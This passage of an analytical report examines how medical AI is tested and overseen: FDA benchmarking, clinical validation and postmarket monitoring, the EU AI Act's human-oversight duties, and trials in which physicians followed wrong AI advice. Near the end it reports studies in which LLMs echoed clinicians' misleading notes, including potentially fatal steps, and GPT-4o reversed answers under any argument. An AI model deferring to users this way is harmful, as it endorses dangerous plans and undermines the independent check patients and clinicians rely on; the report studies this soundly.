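The main advantage of benchmarking is that testers can include many examples of dangerous situations that are rare in ordinary use. Suppose that the chatbot falsely reassures 1 in 100 patients whose potassium is severely raised, and that 1 in every 1,000 conversations involves such a patient. With 300 invented severe cases, testers have about a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. In ordinary use the fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, so observers would need to follow about 300,000 of them to have the same chance of seeing it.

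The weakness is that testers have to think of the cases. If they never imagine a patient who uses a potassium-based salt substitute, they will not learn how the chatbot responds to one. The FDA names three further problems with public test sets: a model may have seen the questions during training, most models may already score near the maximum, and the questions may not resemble real patients. The agency asks whether independent organisations could maintain test sets instead. Innolitics, which advises device makers, likes the idea of a common test set because reviewers could then compare products directly. The drawback is that makers will all prepare for the same test, so a good score will gradually become less informative.

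An explanation of a blood result is hard to mark because it has no single correct wording. The FDA wants makers to set their methods and pass marks in advance and to use expert markers who are independent of both the device maker and the model's developer. An LLM used as a marker would have to be equally independent. Innolitics welcomes LLM marking because it would cut costs. Experts could mark 1,000 items instead of 10,000, and an LLM trained on their marks could do the rest. That seems reasonable for routine content, but LLMs from different companies are trained on much the same text, so the chatbot and its marker may have the same gaps. If the chatbot leaves out the possibility of a spoiled blood sample and the marker doesn't check for it, the marker will approve the omission every time. Experts would have to recheck some of the approved answers to find such omissions.

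### Five ways of confirming the result in clinical conditions

The FDA accepts that a device with a good benchmark score may not perform as well in real care, so it would add clinical confirmation to benchmark testing. It describes five forms of confirmation, ordered roughly by rigour and by how much they expose patients to the device. It does not expect a prospective study of every product.

In a retrospective evaluation, the maker runs the device on inputs from past patients, adding some invented ones where real data are scarce. For the chatbot, these could be last year's potassium results and the messages patients sent about them. This exposes the software to misspellings, incomplete medication lists and other flaws that test authors tend to leave out. But it tests conversation poorly, because a patient's second question depends on the first answer, and last year's patients were replying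 to a nurse rather than to the chatbot.

In shadow deployment, the tool's output is hidden from everyone involved in care. This can reveal faults in the hospital's own systems, such as results that arrive before the medication list has updated. It suits a tool that advises doctors, because researchers can compare the hidden recommendation with what the doctor did. For a patient-facing chatbot, it has the same limits as the retrospective method, because patients cannot reply to messages they have not seen.

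Patient-actors make it possible to test the whole exchange. One actor can mention the vomiting only if the chatbot asks, and another can keep pressing it about tonight's tablet. The method is well suited to finding drift. But the actors are playing scripted roles, so they aren't worried about their own hearts and don't have to decide whether to take a tablet when the session ends.

In clinician adjudication, qualified people judge what the device produced in real cases. The FDA mentions both blinded and unblinded versions, and blinding is worth the trouble because of automation bias. The agency also suggests comparing the device with either the consensus of a panel of clinicians or the performance of a median clinician in practice. A panel may agree that a careful reply should mention the possibility of a faulty sample, while a median clinician with a full waiting room may leave it out, so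 a chatbot that omits it could fail against the first standard and pass against the second. Adjudicators also judge the text and not its effects, so they might well approve "your blood-pressure tablet can push it up" as accurate and never learn that the patient stopped taking the tablet.

A prospective study follows real patients as they use the device, sometimes with random assignment. Of the five methods, it is the best way to learn what patients do after reading the chatbot's explanation, such as whether they keep taking their tablets and return for the repeat test within three days. The Chinese hospital trial by Chen and colleagues detected shifts in prescribing and testing that a panel of experts could not have worked out from the chatbot's replies.

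Even so, a trial of 10,000 conversations with the potassium chatbot would include only about ten severe results, and most likely no false reassurance. It would also test only one version of the product. The FDA concedes that makers may not be able to base the size of these studies on the usual measures of effectiveness, and asks how they should choose it instead. For this chatbot, the best combination would probably be a large set of invented severe cases, a round with patient-actors, and a trial that counts missed tablets and repeat tests. Shadow deployment would add less than these, though it sounds closer to real use than most of them.

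### After release: monitoring, and what it can replace

The FDA describes three possible components of monitoring. The maker could repeat the benchmark at intervals and compare the scores with thresholds set in advance. Independent clinicians could review a sample of real conversations. Someone could also watch for drift, a decline in performance as the patients, the data or the model change. The agency asks whether other AI systems could do some of this work, but notes that they too would need testing.

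When a company builds its chatbot on another company's model, the model's behavior may change for reasons outside the chatbot maker's control. Repeating the benchmark would show whether known skills had gotten worse, if the maker learned of the change in time. US law already lets makers describe certain modifications in advance in a predetermined change control plan, then make them without a new application. Hall Render points out that such plans don't fit generative AI well, because the important changes are hard to specify beforehand.

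The FDA also raises the idea of a voluntary master file, in which a model's developer would give the agency confidential information about the model's training data, its known failures and the developer's commitments to announce updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission, but would still have to prove that their own products are safe. The FDA recognises that developers have little incentive to disclose so much.

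The most consequential idea in the paper, which the FDA is still considering, is to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors it more thoroughly after release. Innolitics, which proposed something similar to the agency in 2024, argues that a study before release covers only one version of the device and one group of patients, and may bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. Monitoring covers the product as it changes and can catch failures that nobody predicted, so Innolitics expects the FDA would get more evidence at lower cost to makers. Innolitics sells regulatory services to those makers, but its argument about the limited scope of premarket studies is sound.

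How well the trade works depends on the fault. Suppose that the potassium chatbot holds 20,000 conversations a month and that clinicians review a random 5% of them. With the error rate assumed above, it would falsely reassure a patient with a dangerous result about once every five months, and the reviewers would see such a conversation about once in eight years. Complaints would not reveal these errors either, since patients cannot report an error they do not recognise. Clinicians could instead review every conversation about a severe result, roughly 20 a month, but only because the danger is already known. They could not select conversations this way to find a fault that nobody has foreseen, and unforeseen faults are the main reason for relying on monitoring.

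The trade therefore looks reasonable where errors are frequent and mild, as with advice on poison ivy, and weak where they are rare and grave. The FDA could use the grid to draw that distinction but has not yet done so. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not set the amount of evidence for each region of the grid or show how the regions relate to the three existing device risk classes.

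Makers would also have to accept monitoring after release. When the FDA consulted earlier on monitoring AI devices in real use, patients asked for stronger reporting after release, according to the trade news site MedTech Dive, but device companies wanted the agency to rely on its existing rules, and industry groups opposed universal requirements. The American Hospital Association was more favourable, suggesting that detailed monitoring plans could make clearance quicker, according to 24x7, a magazine for hospital equipment staff. It complained that more than 96% of AI devices go through 510(k), a route that is based on similarity to an existing device and limits how many uses a maker can apply for at once.

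### Who should answer for the errors

The discussion paper drew more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients and supports responsible innovation, a position compatible with the FDA's grid and with many other approaches. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) calls the two axes "a meaningful conceptual advance" but says they need refinement. The Chamber, a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, also wants the FDA to keep software that is not legally a device out of the framework. Covington also notes that the FDA's paper does not help developers determine whether their products are devices.

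Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing health care providers are pressing the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that the companies that make the devices are best equipped to evaluate them.

They are surely right about the evaluation of the software. A doctor may go an entire career without seeing a fault that appears once in 100,000 conversations. The maker can test for it, collect reports from every hospital, and correct it everywhere at once. Holding the doctor responsible would create a duty to prevent harm without the power to do so, which Gaube and colleagues warn against. When a chatbot speaks directly to patients, there may be no doctor involved.

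The providers' case is weaker on how the software is used. The hospital decides which results the chatbot may explain, connects it to the medical record and decides who receives its escalations. If the chatbot correctly refers a patient with a potassium of 6.8 to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends, the failure is the hospital's. Hall Render therefore advise hospitals to test such tools locally, train their staff and plan how to handle escalations and incidents. Providers also have a financial interest in who is held accountable.

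The exemption for software that advises clinicians relies on the professional as the main safeguard. If, as claimed, doctors cannot reasonably answer for an AI's performance, that exemption becomes harder to defend for generative AI. The FDA has not taken a position. Arnold & Porter report that the agency asks how makers, clinicians, hospitals, professional societies and standards bodies should divide the work of monitoring. The FDA's answer would shape the makers' duties but would not settle malpractice claims, which courts decide mostly under state law.

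### Doubts about legal authority

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices and the states license doctors. An exam for software that does a doctor's work is close to licensing. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over such devices and expect confusion among regulators.

The worry applies less to the tests themselves. A company that wants to sell diagnostic software may already have to give the FDA evidence of its performance, and a benchmark is another way to produce that evidence. The worry is more serious at the autonomous end of the activity axis, where software would prescribe drugs, which state law generally allows only licensed people to do. Accepting later evidence in place of earlier evidence raises a separate problem. Covington reads the paper as keeping the existing standard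 of evidence for devices, and it is unclear how much added uncertainty that standard allows.

Opinion was already split before the paper appeared. In early 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that AdvaMed, which lobbies for device makers, considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient before and after a device's release, while the American College of Radiology thought the agency needed to update its routes to market.

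Covington estimates that formal policy could take months or years. For earlier kinds of AI, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance followed years later. Meanwhile, it made policy through individual decisions. It accepted the first change control plans in 2020, well before Congress authorised them. Policy on generative AI may develop the same way. One early decision came in December 2025, when the FDA cleared UpDoc, a chatbot that gives insulin instructions under a physician's plan.

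## The European Union's duty of human oversight

In the United States, software can fall outside device law if a clinician is able to review its recommendations. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that covers AI in every sector, requires companies that make "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Organisations that use these systems must appoint people to oversee them. These duties will apply to most AI software that counts as a medical device, but in July 2026 the EU's lawmakers postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

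### What the overseer must be able to do

Suppose that an emergency department buys a triage tool. It reads each new patient's age, symptoms, pulse and blood pressure and proposes one of five levels of urgency, which a nurse confirms or changes. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the official online text of the oversight rule, lists five things that the maker must enable the nurse to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

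- Understand what the tool can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions. The nurse might need to know that the maker tested it on very few children.
- Remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.
- Interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether "level 3, 60%" is a probability or a severity score.
- Decide not to use the tool, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
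- Interrupt the tool with a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state, so that the department can return to manual triage without losing its queue.

A nurse can override the tool's output to protect one patient, or stop the tool when a fault appears to protect those who come later. Awareness of automation bias is a different kind of requirement because it concerns a state of mind. The tool's maker can display a warning or show the nurse past mistakes, but cannot ensure that the nurse remembers them on a night shift.

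Article 14 requires oversight measures in proportion to a system's risks, autonomy and setting, but it does not require a person to approve each output. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, it generally requires at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It has no such rule for medicine. Under this article alone, a hospital could rely on retrospective review or sampling if it could show that this was proportionate to the risk.

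### What the maker owes and what the hospital owes

The Act calls the company that puts a system on the market the provider and the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital, the deployer. Before the sale, the provider must build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The central rule for deployers in Article 26, as summarised in the guide *EU AI Act human oversight*, is that they must ensure overseers have competence, training, authority and support. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with this year's changes marked, lists the deployer's remaining duties. A hospital must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the tool and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the tool appears to present a risk, the hospital must suspend it and alert the provider.

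In the emergency department, the maker supplies the override button and the hospital makes sure that a nurse can press it without getting into trouble. This division is sensible because a software company cannot set a hospital's staffing and a hospital cannot redesign the screen. The Act names knowledge and authority among the conditions for a real check, but not time, which a hospital would have to treat as part of "support". Article 26 also does not require the nurse to form a view before seeing the tool's.

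The Act's oversight duties fit patient-facing software less well, because a person who uses an app privately is not a deployer. If a company sells a diagnostic app directly to patients, the provider's design duties can still apply, but there may be no organisation with a duty to appoint an overseer, unless the company counts as a deployer because it runs the service.

### Two routes to "high-risk"

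The triage tool can become high-risk through device law or through a separate list in the Act.

The device route depends on the Medical Device Regulation (MDR). The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which would reform the MDR, describes the MDR's four risk classes, which run from I (low) through IIa and IIb to III (high). The class determines whether a notified body, an independent assessment organisation, must examine the device before sale. Under the MDR's Rule 11, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A triage tool that ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint could kill the patient, so its maker would struggle to justify a low class.

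A notified body must assess any medical device in class IIa or higher, which makes AI software in those classes high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*, a note by the law firm Taylor Wessing, estimates that this covers the vast majority of AI devices and excludes only a narrow group that manufacturers may certify themselves, such as some class I devices.

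The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes emergency healthcare patient triage and applies regardless of MDR class. A listed system can be exempt if it does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but not if it profiles people. The triage tool does profile people, because EU law defines profiling to include automated evaluation of a person's health.

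The tool qualifies by both routes, but most medical software qualifies only as a device, and the consequences differ.

| | High-risk only as a device | High-risk as emergency triage |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 14 and 26 apply from | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Must the hospital tell patients that it uses the system? | Not under Article 26 | Yes, if it helps decide about them |
| Can patients demand an explanation under Article 86? | No | Yes, if a decision significantly affects them |

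The amended Act does not specify which date applies to a tool that meets both descriptions, so its maker would be wise to prepare for the earlier one.

### What the patient can demand

Suppose the tool rates a man with chest pain as low urgency, the nurse confirms the rating, and he waits three hours while having a heart attack. Article 86 gives a person a right to an explanation from the deployer, here the hospital, if the deployer based a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, the decision had legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The hospital must then clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

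A patient-facing explanation in the sense used so far explains a medical fact, such as "Your troponin is raised, which suggests damage to the heart muscle." Under Article 86, the hospital would instead have to tell the man something like "The software proposed level 4, mainly because of your age and normal pulse, and the nurse agreed." This explanation could help him to complain or sue, but it could not have shortened his wait, because the right to it arises only after the decision.

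Few medical systems fall under Article 86. Annex III covers software for emergency triage, software that public bodies use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services, and software that assesses risk and sets prices for health insurance. It does not cover most software that reads scans, warns of sepsis or recommends drug doses. If a doctor follows such a tool's recommendation and prescribes the wrong dose, the patient has no right under Article 86 to learn what part the software played, although national laws on consent and medical records may help.

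Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Because triage uses health data, only two exceptions apply: explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Both require safeguards. A patient with chest pain is poorly placed to consent freely.

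A hospital can avoid Article 22 by having a nurse make the decision, but under guidance from Europe's data-protection authorities, the nurse's involvement must be more than token, and the nurse must have the authority and competence to change the result. In its December 2023 SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be the automated decision if the party that receives it "draws strongly" on it. A court might apply the same reasoning to triage if nurses almost always accept the level the system proposes.

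Under the GDPR, a person subject to a solely automated decision can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, whichever route made the software high-risk. This leaves an odd gap for software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A patient has a right to an account of the software's part if no human really decided, but if a doctor considered the recommendation and approved it, the patient has no such right under either law.

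### What applies in December 2026

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the European Parliament and Council's amending regulation of 8 July, set the new dates. It attributes the change to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

| Duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| MDR | In application since May 2021, with transition periods for older devices |
| GDPR Article 22 | In application since May 2018 |
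| AI literacy of staff (AI Act, Article 4) | In application since February 2025, but weaker since July 2026 |
| Explanation of decisions (Article 86) | Formally in application since 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for emergency triage | Postponed from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26 for medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

The literacy rule now calls for providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level of it. Lawmakers did not change the date when Article 86 takes effect, but it refers to high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A hospital that received a request for an explanation today could argue that it has no high-risk system yet.

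An exemption for existing systems may matter more than the dates. If a system is put on the market before the duties begin, the Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to it only after a significant change to its design. The Parliament and Council explain that the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that sells one copy of a triage tool in November 2027 could keep selling the same design after the duties begin. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, which should cover many public hospitals, but a private hospital could use an unchanged tool indefinitely. Software rarely stays unchanged for long, so much will depend on which updates regulators consider significant.

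### Whether device reform would remove the duty

Medical devices remain inside the Act for now. The Commission's proposal of December 2025 would move the MDR from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B, where almost none of the Act applies directly. The European Parliament favoured such a move during the negotiations on the July amendments, according to Taylor Wessing, but the final text moved only machinery. For devices, the Commission must instead specify by August 2027 where device law already protects people equally well, and it may limit the overlapping duties there. It may limit the duties in Article 14 but not those in Article 26, so hospitals would still have to appoint overseers. The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce use errors, but it has nothing as specific as Article 14's list, so the Commission would have difficulty calling the two equivalent.

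The larger move is still possible, because the device reform is a separate bill. RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text. The member states adopted their own position on 8 December 2026. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a statement from the German association of testing companies, warned that this position would mean fewer independent assessments and weaker safety requirements for AI. Those companies earn money from assessments, but there is a basis for their warning. If fewer devices need a notified body, fewer are high-risk, even if the Act does not change. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text.

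If the move to Section B goes ahead, both the maker's duty and the hospital's would lapse for ordinary device software. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* notes that the high-risk requirements would return only if the Commission adopted further legislation, and that no draft existed. According to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, the Commission would have to take the Act's requirements into account in that legislation. For machinery, by contrast, the Commission must write equivalent rules that apply by August 2028. Emergency triage would stay on the Annex III list, but the Act does not make clear whether the full duties would therefore still apply to a triage tool that is also a device.

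### A reviewer, but not attention

The industry's main objection is to overlapping obligations, so MedTech Europe (2026), which represents device makers, wants AI requirements written into device law. That request is reasonable, and the rules could move while keeping every power in Article 14. But under the proposed move, the existing rules would stop applying before anyone has written the replacements. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, a campaign paper against a similar move that two European Parliament committees had proposed earlier, argued that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose the safeguards that give it meaning. CPME (2026), the standing committee of European doctors, asked for more guidance "without changing current frameworks".

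A deeper objection is that oversight may not work. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the Act relies on oversight to reduce risk without evidence that it does so. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports a related concern that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because they cannot see how a model reached its result.

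The triage tool's log would show that a nurse confirmed 100 triage levels in a shift, but not whether the nurse looked at the patients first. In either case, the hospital could formally meet Article 26 if it had trained the nurse and given them authority to disagree with the tool. A law that requires a reviewer can't make the reviewer attentive, and trials in which physicians received wrong AI advice show how much attention matters.

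The objection is a strong argument against treating a nurse's confirmation as proof of safety, but a weaker one for dropping the duty. Without Article 14, a maker could sell a tool that hides its limits or has no override, and then even an attentive nurse could do little. A hospital can also invoke the duty when making demands of a supplier, and a nurse can cite it when a manager complains about slow triage. The duty does not settle who is to blame when the nurse misses an error. Gitau notes that the Act requires monitoring and traceability but leaves open how clinician, developer and institution share responsibility.

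Regulators could narrow the gap by writing standards for Article 14 that require makers to test whether typical nurses, working at a typical pace, catch planted errors. Hospitals could repeat the test every few months and compare how often different nurses change the proposed level. The standards are unfinished, so the testing requirement could still be added.

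## Trials in which physicians received right and wrong AI advice

American and European rules both depend on clinicians noticing when an AI's recommendation is wrong. Researchers can test whether they do by giving physicians bad AI advice and counting how often they follow it. In the trials so far, physicians with AI help usually scored higher on average than those without it, but missed a large share of the AI's errors.

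### Planted errors

Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, using ordinary reference sources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Half of the physicians received the model's recommendations unaltered, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six vignettes.

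According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), physicians were marked on naming three possible diagnoses, listing findings for and against each, picking the most likely one and proposing up to three next steps. A physician who accepted a wrong diagnosis from the AI could therefore still earn marks for sensible reasoning.

Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the top diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted gap was 18.3 points.

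These figures probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. They appear to average all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the correct recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on those three cases was about twice as large, or 28 points for the whole score and 37 for the top diagnosis. Also, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so its errors could not have misled the rest.

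The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether a half-wrong AI is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated study of 223 health professionals that made this comparison. Correct advice helped them a great deal, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were alone.

An error rate of one in two is also far higher than any hospital would knowingly accept. Physicians might have become suspicious after the second bad recommendation, or they might do even worse when errors are rare and they have learned to trust the tool. Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram test, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes in detail, came closer to those latter conditions. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 19.8% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion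 was wrong, compared with 79.7% when it was right.

It is less clear how readily physicians defer to AI at work. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help were almost indistinguishable from notes by those who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial cannot show what physicians would have done with a bad assessment.

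### Adopting good advice and resisting bad advice

Planted errors show how much harm bad advice can do, but a hospital also needs to compare that harm with the benefit of good advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues measured both in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (August 2026). They built CORA, an LLM tool that answers questions by searching dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and displays the passages behind each answer.

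Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first chose an answer alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and kept or changed their original choice. CORA made enough errors on its own that the researchers did not need to plant any. Across 736 decisions, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved and one got worse.

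Chanda and colleagues then applied two measures from earlier research on reliance:

- **Adoption of correct advice.** Among decisions where the physician started out wrong and CORA was right, this is the share in which the physician switched to CORA's answer. It happened in 110 of 171 decisions, or 64.3%.
- **Resistance to wrong advice.** Among decisions where the physician started out right and CORA was wrong, this is the share in which the physician kept the right answer. It happened in 31 of 48 decisions, or 64.6%.

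A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both adoption and resistance. Someone who accepted all of the AI's advice would score 100% on adoption and zero on resistance, and someone who ignored it would do the reverse. These physicians were plainly using judgement, but they gave up a correct answer about one time in three when CORA contradicted it.

### When gains exceed losses

The study's results, scaled to 1,000 decisions, come out as follows.

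| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Result after seeing CORA's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 643 | 635 stay right |
| Wrong | Right | 232 | 149 become right |
| Right | Wrong | 65 | 42 stay right, 23 become wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | 60 | All stay wrong |

CORA's advice could improve a decision only in the 232 cases where the physician was wrong and CORA was right. It could mislead a physician only in the 65 cases where the reverse was true. The physicians gained 149 right answers from the first group and lost 23 from the second, a net gain of 126. (They also dropped 8 right answers that CORA had given too, which bad advice cannot explain. That brings the net gain down to 118, matching the rise of 11.8 percentage points.)

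If physicians have *G* chances to gain and *L* chances to lose, then at the study's rates they gain 0.643 × *G* right answers and lose 0.354 × *L*, since they fail to resist wrong advice 35.4% of the time. The advice therefore helps on average as long as *L* is less than about 1.8 times *G* (0.643 ÷ 0.354).

| Situation, per 1,000 decisions | Chances to gain | Chances to lose | Right answers gained | Right answers lost | Net |
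|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The study | 232 | 65 | 149 | 23 | +126 |
| AI and physician equally accurate | 100 | 100 | 64 | 35 | +29 |
| Break-even | 100 | 182 | 64 | 64 | 0 |
| Strong specialist, weak tool | 50 | 150 | 32 | 53 | −21 |

An AI can thus be somewhat less accurate than the physician and still help, because these physicians switched to right answers more readily than to wrong ones. The break-even ratio is rough because the resistance rate is based on 48 decisions, and its confidence interval of 51.0% to 78.4% gives ratios from 1.3 to 3.0. Physicians might also behave differently with a much better or worse tool.

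The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but in medicine some are worse than others. CORA's net benefit would disappear if talking a physician out of a right answer did more than about 6.5 times as much harm as correcting a wrong one did good. That could happen if, for example, the AI mostly corrected minor choices of cream but sometimes talked a physician out of suspecting a melanoma.

### Why a good average can hide poor checking

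CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions. If the physicians had copied all of its answers, they would have scored 87.5% instead of the 82.6% they achieved, but they would have caught none of its errors. A hospital that tracked only average accuracy would see this as an improvement, even though its physicians had stopped overseeing the AI.

Physicians' average performance with AI can look good because the AI is usually right, which gives them more chances to gain from its advice than to lose. As AI improves, the average rises further, even if physicians get no better at spotting the remaining errors. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), AI help raised nine primary care physicians' adherence to guidelines from 50.5% to 70.0% across 200 scenarios. This large benefit is good evidence for using the tool,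 but not evidence that the physicians could supervise it.

### Citations that make wrong answers convincing

Chanda and colleagues found that citations helped the physicians but also made CORA's wrong answers harder to resist. Many people expect citations to solve the problem of wrong advice, since a physician can read the source instead of taking the AI's word. The US test for exempt software depends on much the same idea.

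| | Physician judged that a source supported CORA's answer | Physician judged that no source did |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted correct advice | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Physicians were very good at rejecting the AI's wrong answers when the sources looked irrelevant, but they also rejected many right ones. When a source seemed to support a wrong answer, they abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. They often failed to notice when a passage covered the right disease and drug but did not establish that the drug suited the patient.

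A source that seemed to support CORA's answer was useful evidence that the answer was right, but physicians treated it more like proof. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when the majority saw at least one supporting source, and 65.8% of the time when the majority did not.

The study did not randomly assign good and bad citations, so it does not prove that the citations caused the difference. Physicians rated the sources after seeing CORA's answer, and some may have rated them generously because the answer had already persuaded them. The group with wrong but apparently supported answers is also very small. However, the conditions favoured careful checking, because the software highlighted the relevant sentences and physicians could not continue until they had rated every source. In a clinic, doctors can feel reassured by the presence of citations without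 opening any of them.

Chanda and colleagues suggest that software should warn users when its search found little, and should distinguish a source that proves an answer from one that is only on the same subject. Both ideas seem worth testing, but the second requires the software to assess its own evidence correctly. CORA failed to do this when it cited an irrelevant passage for a wrong answer.

Other forms of explanation have had similar results. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, describe a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy, and adding visual explanations did not remove the harm. They also cite work by Umerenkov and colleagues, who found that LLM explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained significant errors. An explanation gives a reviewer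 something to check, but it can also persuade them to accept the AI's answer, and for a busy reader the persuasion may be the larger effect.

### Who should judge first?

If physicians defer because they see the AI's answer too early, having them answer first could help. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. They worked through up to six vignettes in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, while the other answered first and then revised. In both groups, the software could also show where physician and AI agreed and disagreed, and comment on each diagnosis.

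Physicians using only conventional resources scored 75%. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The difference between these two groups could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who saw it second.

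This does not show that AI-first is safer. The AI alone averaged 87%, so any arrangement that led physicians to follow it more closely would tend to raise their scores. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors, so they could not measure which order better helps physicians resist them. They found that among physicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose after the AI's input in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Answering first may help, but it is clearly not enough, since CORA's users also answered before seeing the advice and still gave up a third of the correct answers that it contradicted.

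An AI that receives the physician's diagnoses first can also largely repeat them instead of giving an independent second opinion. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked whether the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's. It did in 3% of cases when the AI worked first, and in 48% when it had already received the physician's answers.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested this more systematically. They gave 21 configurations of eight models 61 difficult published cases, either alone or with a clinician's notes, and told the models to do their own analysis. The misleading notes left out the correct diagnosis and proposed tests or treatments that an inexperienced clinician might choose. They reduced the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 5.4 percentage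 points on average, with effects ranging from a loss of 29.8 points for GPT-4o to essentially none for Gemini 3 Pro. Expert notes raised the share by 20.4 points, partly because the models could repeat the correct diagnosis from the notes.

The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the proposed steps that expert raters considered potentially fatal, compared with 11.1% for Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting. To a doctor, such a reply would look like independent confirmation of a bad plan.

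Newer and more powerful models may resist bad notes better, but they can also be harder to correct. When Lopez and colleagues argued with the models, GPT-4o almost always changed its answer, whether the argument was right or wrong. The versions of GPT-5 that reason before answering rarely gave up a correct diagnosis, but they accepted a valid correction only about 27% of the time.

Stating that the clinician was not confident restored the lost diagnoses in all three models that Lopez and colleagues tested this way, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the answers cut the repetition of potentially fatal suggestions from 32.1% to 5.3%, but it also discarded some helpful steps.

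A cleaner solution is for the physician and the AI to judge in parallel, with neither seeing the other's answer until both have finished. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, recommend that clinicians judge either before the AI or in parallel with it, and that an independent second clinician settle any disagreement. They reason that a second opinion helps only if it is wrong on different cases from the first.

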